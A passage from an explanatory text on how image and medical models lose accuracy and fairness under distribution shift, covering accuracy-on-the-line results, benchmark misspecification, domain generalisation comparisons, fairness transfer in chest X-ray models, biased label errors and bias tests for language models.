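For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained models on one dataset and measured standard accuracy on held-out examples from it and shifted accuracy on the other dataset. They plotted each model as a point, with both axes on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. As on the logit scale, the points lie much closer to a straight line than on a percentage scale.

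In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected equivalent | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
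| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Most models lost accuracy on the shifted sets, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, or training it longer or on only a fraction of the data, moved it along the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on the shifted sets, but hardly ever off it.

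The satellite and wildlife pictures come from WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020 to study shifts that arise in practice. Each dataset records a domain for every example, such as the hospital, camera or year it came from. The test either uses domains that were not in the training data or scores each model on the group where it performs worst. A separate test set from the training domains measures standard accuracy.

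FMoW-WILDS tests how well models classify satellite pictures taken at least three years after the ones they were trained on. A model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so good results in Europe can't make up for bad ones in Africa. Across models, this score had a nearly perfect linear relationship with accuracy on pictures like those in the training data.

Standard accuracy did not predict accuracy on new data for Camelyon17-WILDS. In this dataset, models decide whether small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals contain tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data, and they differ mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model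 did not remove the spread.

Miller and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, one of the simplest artificial changes. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original pictures and accuracy on the noisy ones was weak, with an R² of 0.44.

### Why a line can appear at all

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model that produces a line. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and that the features of each example scatter around the point yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

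probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(standard accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term gives a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers, but it is close to zero because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given θ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 97.7% standard accuracy has about 91.9% accuracy after the shift, and one with 84.1% has about 75.8%.

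The derivation works because Δ is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift happens to be along a feature that some models rely on heavily, the second term is large for those models and their accuracies no longer fall on the line. The same happens if an attacker chooses the shift after looking at the models.

The mathematical model also stops predicting a linear relationship between the two accuracies when noise is spread differently from the data. Real pictures vary far more in some directions than in others, while ordinary random noise is equally strong in all of them. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise that varies in the same directions as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the mismatch is one cause of failure, although nobody has a comparable explanation for the hospital data.

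### From the line to a policy

A tempting argument starts from these results:

1. Across models, higher standard accuracy goes with higher shifted accuracy.
2. The shifted test sets resemble the shifts that models meet in use.
3. So raising benchmark accuracy is enough to make models work in use.

Miller and colleagues say researchers should not work only on standard accuracy. A 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues came closer to recommending this. As quoted in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023), it advised anyone who wants a more robust model that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". ID, for "in-distribution", refers to the standard test.

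Even if both premises are true, "enough" is too strong. In the example with a slope of 0.7, a developer who needs 97.7% accuracy in use has to reach about 99.8% on the benchmark, and perhaps no one knows how to do that. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the higher-scoring of two models will probably do better in use.

That conclusion also applies only to models on the same line. Networks trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) stayed on the common line for satellite pictures but fell on a different one for wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn to handle varied camera angles from ImageNet's photographs. This would help with a new wildlife camera but be of little use with satellites, which always point straight down.

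### Whether the test sets contain the harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute the premise that the test sets resemble the shifts that matter. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to illustrate their concern. Researchers trained a model to detect a collapsed lung, and it learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The tube would still be a helpful cue at another hospital with the same practice, but it would fail for patients not yet diagnosed, who most need the model.

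An invented example with two features shows when a test can reveal this kind of problem. A model has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures in every dataset. The background, grass or sand, gives the right answer for a share p of pictures, and p differs between datasets. If the model uses the background for a share r of pictures, chosen at random, and the shape for the rest, then

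accuracy = 0.80 × (1 − r) + p × r

| Use of background (r) | Standard test, p = 95% | Test A, p = 90% | Test B, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 85% | 45% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 10% |

In test A, the background still indicates the right animal most of the time, so models that rely on it more have both higher standard accuracy and higher shifted accuracy. A researcher who had only test A would see the two accuracies fall on a perfect line and might conclude that relying on the background does no harm. In test B, most of the cows stand on sand, and the ranking of the models by shifted accuracy reverses.

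By the formula, using the background lowers accuracy whenever p is below 80%, so the cue can cause harm without reversing. With p = 60%, grass still indicates a cow more often than not, but a model that relies entirely on the background gets 60% accuracy, while a model that uses the shape gets 80%.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. They prove that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (the strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data) disappears. A forerunner of their paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains the central condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough relative to the noise. They call a dataset misspecified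 if researchers use it to test robustness to spurious correlations but it contains no such shift.

They then audited datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, another widely used collection. They judged most of these datasets to be misspecified because they showed accuracy on the line, and only a few met their conditions. To find more datasets that do, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events that break up the usual associations without any action by researchers. A pandemic, for instance, could change which patients a hospital X-rays and on which machine. Stanford HAI reports that the team also examined Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well.

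Calling a test set "misspecified" means only that it is unsuitable for one particular purpose. A biologist who wants to add ten more cameras of the same make in the same forest may face only mild shifts, and a test set where accuracy on new data rises in a clean line with the benchmark score could predict the result very well. The audit shows that most popular test sets could not reveal a harmful reversal, so a line on those sets is no reason to think that reversals are rare. It does not estimate how often reversals happen in use, and keeping only the test sets without a line would not provide that estimate either.

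### Pictures on which better models do worse

Even when models with higher standard accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, they can do worse on some kinds of pictures, because shifted accuracy is an average over the whole test set. Suppose a shifted test set contains 900 pictures like those in test A and 100 like those in test B. The three models then score 80%, 81% and 82%, in the same order as on the standard test. But on the 100 unusual pictures, accuracy falls from 80% to 10% as standard accuracy rises.

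Olawale Salaudeen, the lead author of the audit, looked for such groups in real test sets with a different team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a search method called OODSelect. It needs no information about which group an example belongs to:

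1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's standard accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each shifted example correctly.
3. Find a subset of S examples for which the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the subset, across models, is as low as possible.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method instead gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

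corr(standard accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S, and λ sets how strictly. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

The next table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
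| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected pictures.

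A search through thousands of examples for a pattern can find it by chance, so the team used one group of models to guide the search and calculated the reported correlations on a separate group. The inverse pattern still appeared in the second group, which is evidence that the subsets capture more than accidents in how particular models behaved. The pattern was weaker but persisted when the two groups contained different families of network. It also appeared in rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't distort. Independent searches for subsets of different sizes chose many of the same examples.

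Two comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply collected difficult pictures. *OODBench* (2026) found a similar distinction between unfamiliar pictures and merely hard ones in large vision-language models. Losses on the two kinds of picture had a correlation of −0.65, whereas 1,000 resampled sets of hard pictures all had correlations above 0.9 with the original hard set.

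These checks make it unlikely that the search alone created the inverse pattern, but they don't establish that spurious correlations are the cause. Wrong labels produce the same pattern, because better models contradict them more often. The comparison with the most frequently missed pictures doesn't rule out wrong labels, since a mislabelled picture on which the models disagree would not be among them. The search also tests new models on the same examples, so it doesn't show whether next year's X-rays would contain a similar group.

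It is also hard to say what the selected pictures have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of pictures were labeled with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set, and the mix of sexes and races also differed. These differences are modest, and a hospital could not use them to identify patients at risk. The team asked AI models to describe the selected pictures, but the descriptions were unreliable. One description for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The team notes that models may use features that people can't see.

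The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect. With a correlation of −0.60, the best models could lose half a percentage point on the subset, or twenty. The team counts any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, a far looser standard than the R² values near 0.99 that Miller and colleagues reported for their best cases. OODSelect is good evidence that average accuracy can rise while better models do worse on a large group of cases, but it is weaker evidence about how much worse they do.

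### How the choice of models can hide an inverse pattern

The pattern in a scatter plot also depends on which models the researcher includes. Teney and colleagues showed this with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Using ten random starting points for each network, they produced 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions with higher standard accuracy were less accurate on data from the new hospital.

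The range of standard accuracies was narrow, so the researchers also trained classifiers in batches of 24, with a penalty whenever two of them relied on the same features. These models covered a much wider range. As their standard accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Then they drew the plot as earlier researchers might have, keeping only the ordinary models with ten epochs of training and putting all ten networks in one chart. The inverse pattern disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar standard accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital, the shape that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The falling trend still held within each network, but differences between the networks hid it.

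Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns in four. One of the four comes from Wild-Time, a successor to WILDS that focuses on changes over time. A small language model reads the abstract of a scientific preprint and assigns it to one of 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts come from a different period than the training abstracts. The versions of the model with the best standard accuracy were not the most accurate on the other period. Another is Waterbirds, a synthetic set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, but the dataset's makers deliberately removed this link from the test data, so the inverse pattern there is less surprising.

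The researchers concede that they can't estimate how common such cases are, and the Camelyon17 experiment retrained only the last layer of each network. But their point about method holds even if such cases are rare. Anyone who discards every model with less than the best standard accuracy can't find out whether one of those models would have done better on new data. Developers can avoid this problem by taking versions of a model from several stages of training and testing each on at least a small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used.

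### Whether robust training methods keep their benefit

Since a higher benchmark score isn't always enough, researchers have designed training methods for unfamiliar domains, a field called domain generalisation. A model is trained on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then applied to one it has not seen, such as sketches. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. CORAL gives the model's internal features similar averages and spreads in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in all the training domains, in the hope that it will also be best in a new one.

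By 2020, papers on such methods had reported steady progress, but each used its own networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They ran nine algorithms, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest, with 20 random choices of settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

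Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz paid particular attention to how a developer chooses the final settings without data from the new domain. A developer can use held-out examples from the training domains, or leave out each training domain in turn and test the model on it. DomainBed includes both rules, as well as an "oracle" rule that uses data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle rule a valid basis for a benchmark. Many earlier papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so some may have used the test data.

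Ordinary training, carefully tuned, beat the best published results on four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Best published method | Ordinary training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (household objects) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These gains are not a fair measure of the training methods, because DomainBed used a ResNet-50 for the photographic datasets, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison within DomainBed is more informative because all the algorithms used the same networks, and no specialised method was consistently better than ordinary training there either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports the same outcome in a second large benchmark, where neither IRM nor a version of CORAL improved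 on ordinary training on any dataset. By contrast, such methods succeeded on Colored MNIST, a set of digits to which researchers had added a misleading colour.

The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues suggests one reason the benefit disappeared. Colored MNIST contains a cue that reverses between training and test, but most of the natural datasets apparently don't. If the background still helps on a test, as in test A, that test can't measure the benefit of making a model ignore the background. If this is right, the null results reflect the choice of datasets more than the quality of the methods.

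The rules for choosing among trained networks can also distort the comparison. Under the oracle rule, DomainBed considered only the final version of each network, after a fixed number of steps. Under the rule that uses held-out examples from the training domains, it picked the network with the best standard accuracy. Work by Teney and colleagues suggests that, on some datasets, a method's advantage in a new domain may fade during training or come with lower standard accuracy. Either rule could miss such an advantage. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises the opposite concern, that information about the test domains may leak into this kind of evaluation and inflate the scores.

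Later comparisons found that a method's benefit depends on the type of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) grouped datasets by whether the shift mainly brings in new kinds of input or mainly changes the association between features and labels. Algorithms that did well on one group showed limitations on the other. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that even among benchmarks built for the same problem, the best methods on one performed poorly on another. It concluded that some of these benchmarks are not meaningful measures of the methods. A developer who picks a method from a single leaderboard may therefore get one that is poorly suited to the shift in their own data.

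Some researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy directly from unlabelled new data, without using the line. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such algorithms. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, the same pattern as in image robustness. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) instead looks for warning signs inside the network, relating how it arranges familiar images to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

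Specific knowledge did help on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found that strongly altering the training pictures greatly reduced the spread of accuracies at the new hospital, though it didn't eliminate it. According to Teney and colleagues, the leading methods on the dataset add knowledge about the task and achieve higher standard and shifted accuracies than the best in Teney and colleagues' own experiments. Pathologists know that laboratories stain tissue differently, so a developer can vary the colours during training. That remedy depends on somebody having identified the difference beforehand, so it wouldn't help with a cue like the chest tube if nobody had noticed it.

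## Fairness measured at one site and at another

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants it to work about equally well for all its patients. The developer may have checked this, but usually on patients at another site. Models that are more accurate than others on one dataset often remain more accurate when the data change. Fairness is less stable, because a gap between two groups can appear if errors become more common in only one of them.

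Two error rates matter most in diagnosis:

- false negative rate = ill patients the model misses ÷ all ill patients
- false positive rate = healthy patients the model flags ÷ all healthy patients

The fairness gap between two groups can be the difference in their true positive rates or in their false positive rates. Equalised odds is a stricter standard that requires both rates to be the same for every group.

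Suppose a model misses one in 20 advanced cases of a disease and half of early cases, in both women and men. At hospital A, 160 of the 200 ill women and 160 of the 200 ill men have advanced disease. Hospital B invites women for a scan before they have symptoms, so only 40 of its 200 ill women have advanced disease. Among its 200 ill men, 160 have advanced disease, as at hospital A.

| Invented example | Ill | Missed | False negative rate | Healthy | Flagged | False positive rate |
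|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, women | 200 | 28 | 14% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Hospital A, men | 200 | 28 | 14% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Hospital B, women | 200 | 82 | 41% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Hospital B, men | 200 | 28 | 14% | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The model would give the same answer for the same scan at both hospitals, but the gap in the rate of missed cases is zero at hospital A and 27 percentage points at hospital B. Overall accuracy falls only from 89.2% to 86.5%, and the false positive rates still match, so a buyer who checked only those figures would not notice the gap.

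### Chest X-ray models away from home

On real X-rays, a network's fairness at one hospital does not reliably predict its fairness at others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Each network was trained to detect one of four things: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. The researchers trained one network for each combination of these four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 choices of settings and three random starts.

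The comparison used false negative rates for the three diseases. For "nothing wrong" it used false positive rates, because a false positive there means telling an ill patient that they are healthy. In both cases the gap measures underdiagnosis.

On Boston X-rays, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was 20 points. Group distributionally robust optimisation, applied to groups of patients, could close this gap with little loss of overall performance, as could adversarial methods such as DANN. These adversarial methods train a second network alongside the first to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and penalise the first network when the prediction is correct. Fairer models were sometimes worse in other ways. On the "nothing wrong" task,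 for example, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Yang and colleagues then compared each model's fairness in Boston with its fairness on the other collections, for all 16 combinations of task and patient grouping.

| Correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Pairs |
|---|---|
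| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

Overall performance correlated strongly between Boston and the other collections in every pair, but fairness correlated strongly in only some pairs. For fluid around the lungs and age, the fairness correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked well. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

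These correlations do not measure how large the gaps became. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the eight pairs involving race depend on a single outside collection. The results are strong evidence that fairness can fail to transfer, but they don't show that a hospital faces a one-in-three risk of the fairest model being a bad choice.

To find out which group a shift harms, the researchers split the new gap into parts:

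gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

One model, trained on Stanford X-rays to recognise "nothing wrong", had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there (a gap of −0.1 points). On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. This widened the gap to 3.2 points (3.0 from the rounded figures), with more underdiagnosis among women. A repair aimed at women's X-rays would therefore help more than one that treated all patients alike.

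Differences in disease rates between groups explained only part of the unfairness. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced a test set so that every group had the same share of ill patients, some gaps shrank but large ones remained.

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing one using only data from the original site. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping, they compared each rule's choice with the model that was fairest on the outside data. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original site was not the best rule. Models whose internal features contained less information about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere on average, and DANN, which removes such information, did best among the training methods.

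One plausible reason is that a link between, say, age and disease in Boston may not hold in Hanoi, so a model that relies on age will make different mistakes there. Removing demographic information isn't always right, though, because some of it is medically useful. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

### What newer models change

The networks in that study used DenseNet-121, a design from 2017. Developers of medical imaging systems increasingly start from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models on three datasets. Performance still differed by age, but it was more equal by sex and race. All six were worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain, so these newer models still rely on the drain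 as a cue.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, directly tested the effect of removing demographic information. They trained small classifiers on the features that foundation models compute from an X-ray, then erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could read from those features. On the Stanford data, this reduced the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 from 16.7 to 5.4 points with one foundation model, BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with another, RAD-DINO. But with BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points less underdiagnosis than the comparison group to 3.5 points more.

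This supports the link between demographic information and unfairness, but only within one dataset. Askari and Golnari did not test the altered features at a second site, and they used all the patients, including the test patients, to decide what to erase. A more flexible classifier could still distinguish men from women almost perfectly using the RAD-DINO features.

They also trained separate classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and report a different pattern of unfairness there. Part of the difference arises because they used the largest age group in each dataset as the comparison group, which was 60 to 80 at Stanford and 40 to 60 at the NIH. In both datasets, the underdiagnosis rate was roughly 6 to 10 points lower for patients aged 60 to 80 than for those aged 40 to 60. Two audits can therefore appear to disagree because their comparison groups differ.

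A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly for every group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares systems that write reports on chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had the smallest gaps by race and age on one measure of report quality. But its overall score was 16.1, less than half the FairLLaVA system's 34.3. A hospital needs to see each group's error rate as well as the difference between groups.

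*Stride-Net* (2026), which proposes a new way to make X-ray models fairer, describes the improvements from earlier methods as often inconsistent across datasets, patient groups and places of use. But some have helped on outside data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on medical images. They used it to produce equal numbers of images for each demographic group while keeping the original mix of diagnoses, then trained a classifier on both real and generated images. With chest X-rays, the fairness gap on an outside dataset was 44.6% smaller than without the generated images. With skin images, the gap shrank by a factor of 7.5.

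The generator could also learn from images without diagnoses, which hospitals have in large numbers. This may give it an advantage over methods that only reweight labelled examples. None of these studies repeated the comparison of fairness at the original site and at other sites across thousands of models, so the share of negative correlations might differ for foundation models.

### Finding out what kind of shift occurred

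Splitting a gap into each group's change in error shows which group is worse off, but not why. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal diagram to look for the cause. An arrow in the diagram means that one variable directly influences another. For skin disease, the variables are demographics (A), the patient's condition (Y) and the photographs (X). Demographics influence the condition, and both influence the photographs. Another variable, S, represents the site. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between sites even among cases where its other direct causes are the same.

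| Arrow | What differs between the sites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S → A | Who the patients are | One clinic has older patients |
| S → Y | Which conditions similar patients have, or how doctors label them | One region has more sun damage |
| S → X | How the same condition appears in the data for similar patients | One clinic uses a different camera |

A shift with several arrows is a compound shift. Schrouff and colleagues use the diagram to work out when fairness will transfer. The gap in equalised odds stays the same if X is independent of S given Y and A, meaning that patients from the same group with the same condition produce similar data at both sites. This does not hold in the invented example, because ill women at hospital B were at an earlier stage of disease than ill women at hospital A.

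The researchers use conditional independence tests to decide which arrows to draw. These tests check whether a variable still differs between sites after adjusting for its direct causes. Suppose that at each of two clinics, eczema makes up 30% of cases among patients under 40 and 10% among older patients. If half of the first clinic's patients are under 40, eczema makes up 20% of its cases. If only a quarter of the second clinic's patients are under 40, eczema makes up 15% of its cases. Reweighting the patients to the same age mix removes this difference, so the diagram needs an arrow from site (S) to age (A) but none from site to skin condition (Y).

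When there are more variables, the researchers train a classifier to predict the site from the direct causes and use its output to calculate the weights. They then test whether the weighted averages still differ. For photographs, they compare a model's predictions instead of individual pixels.

Schrouff and colleagues applied this to a model they had trained on 12,024 cases from an American online dermatology service. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on American test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The tests found all three arrows. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. Among older women with one diagnosis, for example, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

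Their other case shows that fairness can fail to transfer within a single hospital. They trained a model on records from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

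The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units.

| Accuracy gap between age groups | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| General units | about 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Cardiac units | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

Such an adjustment would still work if the cardiac units only had more old patients, because the error rate within each age group would be the same. But the tests found that patients of the same age also had different illnesses and treatments there, so the adjustment corrected for errors that the model no longer made. If it favoured patients aged 45 to 64 to offset their disadvantage in the general units, it would have increased their advantage in the cardiac units.

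Other remedies have similar limits. A developer can restrict a model to features that meet the conditions for transfer, but this doesn't work if the site directly affects the label. In the intensive care example, this restriction would have left no usable features.

The method needs labelled cases from the new site and a correct diagram. A test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that nothing changed. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the tests to find problems, not to certify that a feature is safe to use. Still, a few hundred labelled cases could stop a hospital from buying a fix for the wrong shift.

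### Errors in the labels

All these comparisons count a model's errors against recorded labels, which may be wrong. Researchers often simulate labeling mistakes by flipping labels at random, but real mistakes are likely to depend on who the person is. For example, people with little access to healthcare may have high blood pressure that no doctor has recorded.

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared random and biased label errors using 22 types of model and 15 tabular datasets on subjects such as income, loans and hospital stays. To create biased errors, they chose one group in each dataset and flipped some of its labels, mostly in one direction. In the blood pressure data, for example, they changed "ill" to "healthy" for some of the people living in poverty. They flipped 30% of the labels in the targeted group, or about 7% of the labels in the whole dataset.

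Random label errors did surprisingly little damage. Robust-GBDT, a model built to withstand them, had an average accuracy of 85.4% with clean training labels and 84.3% when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Biased errors did far more harm relative to how many there were. They worsened fairness across models, and on the income data overall performance barely fell. On the unemployment data, several models became much less fair while accuracy stayed at about 97%.

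Methods designed for fairness were also vulnerable, even when given information about which feature the errors depended on. For one method, the measure of unequal error rates more than tripled. Random errors could also increase unfairness. With 30% random flips in data on colleges, a simple linear classifier's equalised-odds gap between veterans and non-veterans nearly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.124.

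Jackson and colleagues chose the groups based on research into real disparities, but they inserted the label errors by rule, at a rate set high enough to produce a clear effect. The experiment therefore shows the effects biased labels can have, but not how much harm they cause in existing systems.

In ordinary use, the same errors can also affect the test. Suppose that 100 poor patients have high blood pressure but their records show it for only 80. A model trained on such records flags 72 of the 80 and none of the other 20. It misses 10% of ill patients according to the records, but actually misses 28%. If it also misses 10% of ill richer patients, whose records are complete, the audit finds no gap although the true gap is 18 points. Testing on more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to remeasure the blood pressure of a sample of poor patients.

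### Bias tests for language models

Researchers often write their own test data for language models. A template-based bias test uses a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "The nurse was late because ___ missed the bus", and checks whether the model prefers "she" to "he". The test takes little work to repeat with hundreds of occupations, but few people use a language model to fill in single words.

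*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests of this general kind with longer writing tasks. It measured gender bias about occupations in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Scores on the short tests did not correlate significantly with scores on the longer tasks. The model that was least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the longer tasks no more often than would be expected by chance.

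The longer tasks resemble real requests, but the researchers wrote the prompts, so this comparison only partly shows how results differ in ordinary use. A test that swaps "he" and "she" can also miss bias against the way people write. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) lists the example of software for detecting abusive language that was biased against African American speakers. Finding that bias requires testing the software on harmless messages that African American speakers wrote themselves.

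### Whose examples a claim rests on

Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose asking of every fairness claim, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that the program was fair by a different measure. The dispute was mostly about which measure to use, and little of it concerned the data, which came from one county in Florida. The labels for who reoffended were also questionable, because they recorded whether the police had arrested someone again, not whether they had committed another crime.

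*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) supports its claim of fairness for a medical model with 450 X-rays that the developers selected from Stanford data. They balanced the set by race and gender and included only images showing exactly one of five conditions, which left 90 images per condition. If half of those 90 show women and the model misses 20% of cases in both sexes, the 95% margin of error on the gap in miss rates is more than 16 percentage points. Balancing the set makes groups easier to compare, but the set is too small to detect moderate gaps for a single condition, and it leaves out patients with several conditions.

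Lopez-Paz and colleagues want patients, campaigners, journalists and other affected people to collect their own test sets, which they call stress tests. Each has a required score, and a system counts as fair only with respect to the tests it passes. A stress test can contain a single example if one mistake would be unacceptable, such as giving a photograph of a person a non-human label. Its owners can keep the examples secret so that the developer can't train on them. The developer would also attach a digital signature to each prediction, tying it to one version of the model. This would make it harder for the developer to replace the model after a complaint and deny the failure.

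One objection is that the parties can choose tests that suit them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest party could use specially altered examples to make a system pass or fail, so they would allow only real examples. They suggest that people vouch for these under oath where necessary.

That rule doesn't stop people from choosing real examples selectively. A campaigner could collect only a bank's worst loan decisions, and the bank could collect only easy cases. Like ImageNet-A, the campaigner's set would reveal real failures, but neither set would give the error rate for ordinary applicants.

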